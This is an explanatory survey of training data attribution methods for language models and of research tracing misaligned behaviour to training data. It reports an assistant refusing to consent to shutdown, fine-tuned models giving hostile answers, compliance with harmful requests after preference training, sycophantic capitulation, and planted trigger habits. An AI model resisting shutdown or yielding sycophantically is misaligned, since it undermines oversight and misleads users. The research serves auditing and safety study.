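The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the "conceptual gold standard". Researchers delete one document, retrain the model in the same way, and compare how likely the two models are to give the answer. This is the same test as removing a retrieved passage, except that each removal requires a new training run. At 47 days a run, testing 100 documents on the larger Olmo 3 model with one run each would occupy its cluster for nearly 13 years.

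Training one model with a document and one without it is not enough to measure the document's effect, because two models trained on the same text can give different answers. Training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in a random order. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of runs needed grows with 1/σ², where σ is the error the researchers will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Suppose the probability of an answer varies by about 5 percentage points between runs and one document changes it by 0.1 points. Researchers would need 2,500 runs with the document and 2,500 without it to bring the random error in each average down to 0.1 points, which is still as large as the document's effect.

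Such small effects can still be real. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the effects of single examples on a small network were almost invisible in individual runs but appeared in averages over a very large number of them. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 trained models to measure the effects of 50 examples in a training set of only 1,024 passages.

Duplicates can hide each other's effects in a training corpus, just as they can among retrieved passages, and more runs do not help. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the leave-one-out value of an example is exactly zero whenever another example covers the same case. If 40 websites carry the same advice column, each copy scores zero, while the Shapley value gives each a fortieth of the credit. An auditor still has to decide what counts as a copy. A reprint does, but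 a paraphrase or a different columnist's similar advice may have the same effect.

### The influence function

Most methods try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. The influence function, an idea from 1970s statistics, gives the effect of counting one document slightly more or less in training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

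The derivation starts from the loss, L(z, θ), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts document z. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the document's text. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over N documents. If document z gets a little extra weight, ε, training minimises

(1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient is zero. (The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter.) When ε changes slightly, θ has to move so that the gradient stays at zero, which requires

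H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the curvature of the average loss. Now let f be the log-probability of the answer. The influence of z on the answer is

I(z) = df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The last term, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on the document with respect to the parameters. H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions of high curvature because moving the parameters that way would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the corpus. ∇f gives the effect of that change on the answer. Removing a document from the corpus corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/N.

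A model with one parameter shows how this works. It can give only two answers, "report" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and "talk" with probability 1 − p. Of its ten training documents, eight contain "report" and two contain "talk", so training ends at p = 0.8. At that point:

- the curvature H is p(1 − p) = 0.16;
- the gradient of the log-probability of "report" is 1 − p = 0.2;
- the gradient of the loss is −0.2 for a "report" document and 0.8 for a "talk" document.

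A "report" document therefore has an influence of −0.2 × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = 0.25 on the answer "report", and a "talk" document has one of −0.2 × (1/0.16) × 0.8 = −1. These predictions are easy to compare with actual retraining in a model this small.

| Documents removed | Predicted probability of "report" | Probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| One "report" | 0.780 | 0.778 |
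| One "talk" | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| All eight "report" | 0.655 | 0 |

The formula accurately estimates the effect of removing one document but gives no useful estimate for removing all eight. It measures the slope at the current model and extends it in a straight line, so its estimate for eight documents is eight times its estimate for one. Adding up scores can also overestimate an effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* describes two near-duplicates that each look highly influential, although adding both to the training data does little more than adding one. The paper's correction for overlap between pairs of examples made predictions about groups substantially more accurate.

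### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 49 billion billion numbers, so researchers use approximations:

- The gradient dot product ignores curvature and compares ∇f with ∇L(z) directly.
- EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used, treats the model's layers as independent and describes the curvature of each with much smaller matrices.
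- TRAK uses random projections to shrink each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers.
- Backward methods start from the answer and look for its effect on the training documents.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work backward from an answer to the training data. They adjust one copy of the model to make the answer more likely and another to make it less likely, then rank the training passages by how much each passage's loss differs between the two copies. This assumes that influence is roughly mutual: if training on the answer changes the loss on a passage, training on that passage has a similar effect on the answer. To test the method, they removed up to 0.6% of the training data for a small model of literary prose and retrained it. Removing the passages their method ranked highest made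 the model worse at predicting the original outputs than removing passages chosen by three other methods. The test covered only four outputs.

A more basic difficulty is that the derivation assumes training reached a single lowest point of the loss. Developers of large models stop earlier, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions often match retraining poorly in neural networks. They explain that the scores approximate how the final parameters would shift if a document's weight changed and the model had to stay close to its present state. The scores therefore measure the finished model's sensitivity to a document, and may miss what the document did early in training.

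### Matching words

A much faster approach does not use the model's parameters. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. The tool searches trillions of tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and takes 4.5 seconds on average for a response of about 450 tokens.

A match does not show that the model learned the words from that document, or that it would have answered differently without that document. The tool can also miss real causes. In the theft case, novels that made the model lenient might share no phrase with its answer.

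Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test that renamed variables in pieces of code and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but it often failed to rank the true source first for snippets longer than 15 tokens.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports a test of OLMoTrace on moral judgements that OLMo 2 32B made in several languages. Little of the model's text matched the training data word for word. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the intermediate reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so the 1% means little. The low overall overlap is better evidence against the claim that moral answers consist of copied passages.

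### A reply about being shut down

Grosse and colleagues studied a conversation in which a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused and claimed that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers looked for pretraining passages that made this reply more likely in models of different sizes.

In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words with the reply but had little to do with it. One concerned Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing" under their own authority. Another concerned an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". In the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages instead shared a theme with the reply. One was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a crew is about to abandon a ship's computer called Hal. Another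 described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

The desert story contains a wish to stay alive, but no AI and no refusal to obey. If the estimate is right, text about an ordinary human desire helped produce a value that many people would find alarming in a machine. This is another difficulty for step 2 of the corpus argument, the claim that an output has the values of the text it came from.

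No small group of passages accounted for the reply. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the reply's probability by e, or about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, an increase of about 10%, were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight outputs whose scores the researchers plotted. Influence was still uneven. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages supplied 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

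Grosse and colleagues interpret such replies as imitation of training text at an abstract level, because they found no near-identical sentences and no influential passages about complex planning. They admit this is weak evidence against planning, since a general ability to plan might draw on too many passages for any one to stand out. The reply also came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any model they analysed. Their results concern how pretraining made such a reply possible, not why the assistant gave it.

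Word order had a surprisingly strong effect on influence. The researchers invented a president, Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much training on different sentences would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". A sentence that gave the office before the name had a high influence, while one that stated the same fact with the name first had much less. A document can therefore get a low attribution score even if it contains the right information, because the order is unhelpful.

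### Facts and methods of reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They had models with 7 and 35 billion parameters answer 40 of each, then used EK-FAC to rank a sample of 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. They used a sample because ranking the full corpus for a single answer would have taken about as much compute as pretraining.

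For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often demonstrated a method, such as how to calculate the slope of a line, and the same document tended to help with many questions of that type. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones.

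Advice about an unfamiliar dilemma probably resembles the mathematical answers more than the factual ones. The model may draw on many texts that show people weighing loyalty against honesty, none of which mentions a colleague who steals. If so, a search for a passage containing the advice will usually find nothing. The evidence for this comes from simple arithmetic and algebra, and it may not hold for moral questions.

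Ruis and colleagues also checked EK-FAC by retraining, though only on fine-tuning data. Removing the documents it ranked most influential reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number of randomly chosen documents.

### Comparing scores with retraining

In the usual retraining test, researchers delete a random part of the training data, train the model again, and record how well the new model predicts a chosen output. They repeat this with other random deletions, then calculate the rank correlation between the changes predicted from the attribution scores and the actual changes. This correlation, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for random guessing.

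Grosse and colleagues thought such a test would take too much computation for their models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ran it on smaller ones. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance, while the paper's own method, MAGIC, scored 0.97. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods.

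MAGIC works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in each document's weight would have affected the final output, rather than approximating the curvature at the end of training. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting parameters and the order of the documents fixed, so the scores apply to one particular model rather than to the average of many possible models. Someone with a complaint about that model needs scores that are specific to it.

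To reach this accuracy, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation for each output as training the model. Its predictions get worse as researchers remove more data, for example 20%, because it still extrapolates linearly from the current model. It also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Researchers can work around this by treating the first few hundred steps as fixed, but then the scores don't cover the text used in those steps. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC to handle many outputs at once.

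MAGIC does much worse on long training runs than on short ones such as fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over 30,518 steps, the numbers in the backward calculation grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the growth produced usable scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Over 100-step windows starting from a saved copy of a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

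The rankings of individual passages also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same passages with a different random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new rankings barely correlated with the old ones (−0.01 to 0.09). The kinds of text that ranked highest and lowest were more consistent. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages. Deleting all the worked examples left a model unable to solve any of 200 test problems, while models that lost the same amount of randomly chosen text solved 148 on average. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which may explain part of the difference. If moral advice behaves similarly, one columnist's article could rank near the top in one training run and much lower in the next, even if advice columns as a group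 mattered in both.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid most of the retraining by planting text in the training data and checking whether a method finds it. One task in Jiao, Pan and colleagues' *DATE-LM* (2025) hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The attribution methods did substantially worse when the harmless examples included refusals of toxic requests. A refusal resembles an unsafe example in subject and style but takes the opposite moral stance, so a method can find text on the right subject and still pick the refusal instead of the unsafe example. No method was best at every task, and in some tasks a simple classifier did as well or better.

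Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, its top 50 included fewer than 10% of the right ones. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions, TRAK found almost nothing. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, largely because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

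Part of the trouble comes from the loss itself, which makes the documents that taught a fact appear less influential the better the model has learned it. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). In the one-parameter example, the gradient for a "report" document had size 1 − p = 0.2. If training had raised p to 0.99, the size would have been 0.01.

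Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Changing the loss also helped in a retraining test on another set of facts, where removing the documents TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% under the original loss. The experiments used one-token answers, so they do not show how well the changes would work for a paragraph of advice.

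### Methods that disagree

Attribution methods often rank training examples differently for the same output. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words.

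One test measured how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guesses would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently reached 75%. Between families, only the methods based on embeddings and on shared words predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. The comparison does not show which method is right, and the families may be measuring different things. A keyword method often responded to repeated phrases in the instructions, while gradients and embeddings tended to group examples with a similar structure or type of response.

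Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A publisher seeking payment could present a ranking with its articles at the top, and a developer that denies owing anything could present another with the same articles near the bottom. Choosing the method before calculating any scores would make this harder.

### Using scores to change the corpus

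Even an accurate ranking may be a poor guide to what developers should delete. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic outputs in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but also raised the model's perplexity by 21%.

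Influence scores were high for toxic text, but also for common function words and isolated tokens in harmless documents. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic outputs from its score. During pretraining, they penalised only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion parameters, and their writing remained about as fluent.

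The same subtraction could help with moral advice. The log-probability of "Keep quiet about it" depends on grammar, tone and subject as well as on the stance, so a document can score highly without being lenient. An auditor could instead define f as the log-probability of advice to keep quiet minus the log-probability of advice to report. If a document makes both more likely, the two effects would then largely cancel out.

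Matlin and colleagues want developers to use attribution to find which properties make text useful, then test those properties on new data. They report no new experiments. They point out that even if a document helped a model in the past, more text like it may not help, because the model may already have learned what it could from such text. They say their position would fail if criteria found this way did no better than methods that need less computation to choose data, with total computation held equal.

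### What an auditor may claim

Suppose an auditor ranks 5 million documents by their EK-FAC scores for the advice to keep quiet, and the advice column comes first. The auditor may report that, of the documents searched, the column is the one where extra weight is estimated to have raised the probability of the answer the most. The report should give the score as well as the rank, since even the top document may have a tiny effect. It should also give the share of the corpus searched and the method's results in retraining tests on similar models.

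Stronger claims require other evidence.

| Claim about the column | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This model would have answered differently without it. | Retraining without the column and its near-duplicates, compared with removing the same amount of random text |
| It made this model lenient about theft. | The same retraining, tested on many questions about theft |
| Its lenient advice was what mattered, not its subject or style. | Retraining with the advice reversed and the rest of the column unchanged |
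| It would make other models lenient too. | The same result with other random seeds and other model designs |

Fully retraining a leading model is too expensive to do for a single complaint. A cheaper test would start from a saved copy of the model and repeat a short stretch of training, once with the column and once without it. The comparison could support a claim about that stretch, but the effects of earlier training on the same advice would remain in the parameters. Fine-tuning is also shorter than pretraining and so easier to repeat, and most of the successful retraining tests on language models have used it.

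All of these methods require the training text, and those that use gradients also require the model's parameters. The developers of most leading models publish neither, so an outside auditor would need their cooperation to begin.

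## Tracing misaligned behaviour back to training data

People who complain about a model's advice are usually more concerned about the disposition behind it than about any one sentence. If an assistant has become lenient about theft, tracing one lenient answer to one advice column will not do much to correct the assistant. Several groups have therefore tried to trace broader patterns of bad behaviour to the text that caused them, and some then removed that text and retrained the model.

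### From hostile answers to stories about villains

Vetter and colleagues looked for the origins of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues had proposed that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens nasty characters that the model learned in pretraining. If so, an auditor might be able to find the text those characters came from.

The team fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They also fine-tuned fresh copies on good answers about the same subjects. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies to eight general questions 17 to 35% of the time, depending on the model and subject. The rate was below 0.5% for the copies trained on good answers.

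They then compared the two versions of each model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of text. For each one they calculated

shift = average activity after bad answers − average activity after good answers

Both versions had trained on the same subject, so a feature that only responds to medical language should shift very little. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to talk a model out of its rules became more active after training on the bad answers, while features for refusal and empathy became less active.

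A feature can become more active without causing anything. To test for causes, the researchers took models fine-tuned on good answers and steered them with 126 of the features, one at a time. Steering changes the activity h at one layer to

h′ = h + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. About a fifth of the features made the models misaligned while leaving at least 90% of their answers coherent. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more than fine-tuning on bad answers had. The strongest feature in Qwen2.5-7B managed only 16%. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. Steering also worked in the other direction, and turning down one feature in Gemma 2 9B brought its misaligned versions close to 1%.

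This is strong evidence about what controls the behaviour inside the models, but it does not identify any training text. The makers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched one million web documents from the corpus used for Olmo 3. For each of 23 features, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation across a document's tokens and examined the top 1,000.

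Many of these documents described fictional villains, often on fan sites, or concerned domination and coercive control. Others were sarcastic opinion pieces. The documents about control included first-person accounts of abuse, so a feature that makes a model cruel can evidently also activate on text whose writers presumably oppose cruelty.

To test whether such text could itself cause misalignment, the researchers selected 1,000 documents for each of three features and turned them into training examples. In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed stray web formatting but kept each document's content and tone, and the researchers used the cleaned document as the answer to an invented prompt. In another, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows the share of misaligned answers in two of the models. The training settings were the same throughout.

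| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Model-written pairs based on those documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Model-written pairs based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Even the low rates in the top row are hard to interpret, because 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's had become incoherent. The model-written pairs reduced coherence much less, and those based on documents selected using one Gemma model's feature could also misalign the other model.

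The subject matter made a difference, as the last two rows show, but it was not enough without the right form. Vetter and colleagues cannot tell whether the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text was responsible, because they had no villainous questions and answers written by people. They suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one, and that synthetic examples do this efficiently.

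A more serious limit is that the search shows which documents activate a feature in the finished model, not which documents created it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on any of the million documents, but most of their training data probably came from web crawls, so it likely included similar text. The direct test would be to pretrain one model with stories of this kind and another without them, which the team could not afford. The search therefore gives an auditor very little evidence for blaming a model's hostility on a particular fan site.

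### Which bad advice does the damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Afterwards, about 45% of the model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They used influence functions to estimate how much each piece of advice had contributed to this, removed a fifth of the data, and retrained 12 times with different random settings. For comparison, they also used WildGuard, an automatic classifier of harmful text, to choose which data to remove.

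| Fifth of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing more than a thousand pieces of bad advice could therefore make the model worse, possibly because the weaker examples had diluted the stronger ones. Training on only the most potent 5% of the data, fewer than 300 examples, produced misalignment rates of up to 60%. But the weaker examples also caused misalignment, since a model trained on a different 5% gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

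Recognising bad advice is also a different task from finding the advice that changes a model's behaviour. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard distinguished a bad example from a good one 99.98% of the time, and the influence scores did so 92% of the time. Yet removing data by influence score changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing it by WildGuard's score.

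The most influential examples differed between models. For advice about cars, the rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using scores from a Qwen or Llama model, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores.

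This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a dataset as safe in itself. Testing a dataset on Llama gives a supplier only limited evidence about Qwen. But all the models in the study became misaligned after training on these datasets, so a supplier hardly needs to test each model separately before rejecting plainly dangerous advice. Testing the actual model matters more for borderline data.

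Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples influenced the model more than others. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the model less than choosing them by score.

### Tracing a trait instead of one answer

Ordinary influence scores reflect an answer's subject and wording as well as its values. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer in which a model recommended violent revenge and also happened to mention identity checks and speech laws. The main themes of the training text that ordinary influence functions linked to this answer included legal terms, tax relief and food.

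Concept Influence traces a trait instead. Researchers first find a direction, v, in the model's internal activity that tracks the trait, such as "evil". If a(x) is the activity when the model processes text x, then v · a(x) measures how much of the trait is present. Putting this in place of the answer's log-probability in the usual formula gives

I(z) = −∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

For the answer about revenge, the main themes were now slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

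This still requires the curvature term, H⁻¹, which takes a lot of computation. Two shortcuts leave it out. A vector filter scores a training example by v · a(z). A projection difference takes that score and subtracts the score of the answer the model would already have given to the same prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training answer scores 2.2 for leniency about theft where the model's own answer scores 2.0, and a second scores 1.5 where the model's own answer scores 0.1. The vector filter ranks the first answer higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher, by 1.4 to 0.2, because the model has more to learn from it.

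Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest made Qwen2.5-7B less "evil" than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions did. The shortcuts did well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as false medical advice does, but were unreliable when the bad examples were wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

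The team also tried real conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Curation succeeded here, although the curators relied on the model's internal activity rather than on reading the text.

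*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents representation-gradient tracing, which traces individual answers to training examples without computing gradients for the model's parameters. It gives each example a signature with two parts: the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, and the change in internal activity that would make the first token of the answer more likely. Training examples rank highest when their signatures point in nearly the same direction as the bad answer's. The method can also identify single words. After a model had learned from false examples that silver's chemical symbol was "Na", the method highlighted "Na" in those examples.

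Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a change in a model's behaviour to its preference training data. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers averaged the difference in the model's activity between the new and old responses to get a probe, a direction that represents the change. For each pair of answers in the preference data, they subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from that for the preferred one, then ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched the probe.

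| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Effect of removing flagged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Judged by retraining | 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, about the same as influence functions | Less "evil" than with influence functions |
| Vector filter | Judged by retraining | 57 seconds for the same examples | Comparable in some datasets, poor in others |
| Representation-gradient tracing | 98 to 100% of the top 100 examples were harmful ones planted by the researchers | 22 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, against 20 hours for influence functions | Not tested |
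| Probe | Judged by retraining | About $30 for 378,000 pairs, against $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge | Harmful compliance fell by 63% |

The near-perfect accuracy of representation-gradient tracing is less informative than it looks. Li and colleagues hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones, and the harmful ones were very similar to one another. They did not retrain the model without the flagged examples, so they did not measure how much each had contributed. They acknowledge that the method may do worse on biases that build up from countless examples.

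Goodfire got its 63% reduction by removing 30,000 pairs. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an explicit or insulting request and the rejected one refused. When the researchers instead kept the 30,000 pairs and swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels, harmful compliance fell by 78%, and mathematics performance dropped slightly. Swapping the labels left the text unchanged, so, as with Goodtriever's toxic comments, the same text could steer a model towards or away from harmful behaviour.

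### When there is nothing to remove

The same probe method failed on another fault in the same family of models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. Removing the 60,000 pairs that the probe flagged did not reduce how often the model gave in. The researchers could discard over 70% of the data without affecting that rate.

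They found the cause by looking at which models had written the data. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user. Blank's team trained more students on answers from other pairs of models and found that a student's rate of giving in rose with

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C and s_R are the rates for the writers of the preferred and rejected answers. This one number accounted for about three quarters of the variation between students. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models gave a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. As with subliminal learning, a trait passed from one model to another through text that did not display it. An auditor who ranked examples would have found nothing, while one who compared the writers would have found the cause.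 The results come from students of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of question.

Methods for tracing a behaviour to particular training examples sometimes fail. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven of its resulting behaviours, including a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods identified as most responsible. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", so a 10% cut was large enough to remove them all.

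Training only on coding problems also brought out the liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any assistant-like text would elicit it. They note that the habits might instead depend on weak signals spread over all the data. Their experiment approximated full fine-tuning with less compute, so some habits might be easier to remove with full fine-tuning.

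The methods themselves had some use. In a separate test, the pair mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed half of the 12,000 in various ways.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
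| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

Comparing internal activity removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC did, but led to half as much misalignment as EK-FAC. This fits the finding that bad examples differ in their effects. Reading the examples works well when the harm is explicit in the text, and a language model that did only this performed best here. On the preference data, however, Goodfire's probe beat a similar judge.

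### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, which developers often use for the last stage of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, called rollouts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Provenance is harder to define here because the training text has no human author. Each answer depends on the prompt, the model's current parameters and chance, and its effect on the model depends on its score. If researchers leave out an early answer, the model changes slightly and then writes different answers for the rest of training, so they cannot remove one answer while keeping the rest of the training data fixed.

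*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution by planting a habit in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model first trained on ten examples in which the nonsense word "frobnitz" led to the reply "QZXBT". The scoring program then gave a bonus to some answers containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the answers that received the bonus reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of other answers had no effect, so the bonus was a cause of the habit.

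Attribution methods seemed to find the boosted answers. About 40% of the answers they ranked highest were correct, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about the habit, did about as well. The reason lies in how this kind of training converts scores into updates. Each answer gets an advantage,

A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

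If four answers all score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one of them gets a bonus of 8, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so its advantage is 1.5 and the others get −0.5. The bonus creates large gradients wherever it appears, so a method that only detects large gradients will appear to have traced the habit.

Scoring each answer separately was inconclusive. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked an answer with the habit above one without it, after correcting for how fluent the answers were. Chance would give 50%. For one trained model, the figure was 62% on one set of generated answers and 53% on another, a large enough difference to change the conclusion. The gradient for the nonsense word alone was more promising, as it pointed in the right direction in all three runs. However, a nonsense word is much easier to isolate than a value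 such as a lenient attitude to theft, which might be spread over a whole answer.

### An audit in six steps

These experiments suggest a workable order for an audit. Suppose the complaint is that an assistant has become lenient about theft.

1. **Specify the value.** The auditor defines leniency clearly enough that two readers would usually agree about an answer. The test questions should include some that are unlike the original complaint, and the auditor should keep a few back for the end.
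2. **Measure it.** The auditor asks each question many times, of the finished model and of versions saved between stages of training. Blank and colleagues used saved versions to place the rise in sycophancy in preference training.
3. **Attribute it.** The auditor chooses a method before seeing any scores, then ranks single examples and also whole sources, such as the models that wrote them. Simple controls, such as the length of an example or the size of its gradient, show whether the method adds anything.
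4. **Remove or replace the data.** One version of the dataset lacks the flagged examples and another lacks the same number of random ones. A third could keep the flagged prompts with new answers or swapped labels.
5. **Retrain.** Training restarts from the version saved before the suspect stage and runs several times on each dataset with different random seeds.
6. **Measure again.** The auditor repeats the original questions, adds the ones kept back, and checks that the model has not become worse at ordinary tasks.

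If V is the rate of lenient answers, the effect of the flagged text beyond that of random text is

V(random examples removed) − V(flagged examples removed)

In Rosser and Lee's test on financial advice, removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC lowered misalignment from 18.7% to 12.2%. Removing random examples lowered it to 13.9%, so choosing them with EK-FAC accounted for less than 2 points of the drop. If the difference between targeted and random removal is near zero, the auditor has no grounds for blaming the flagged text and should look at the labels, the models that wrote the data, or an earlier stage of training.

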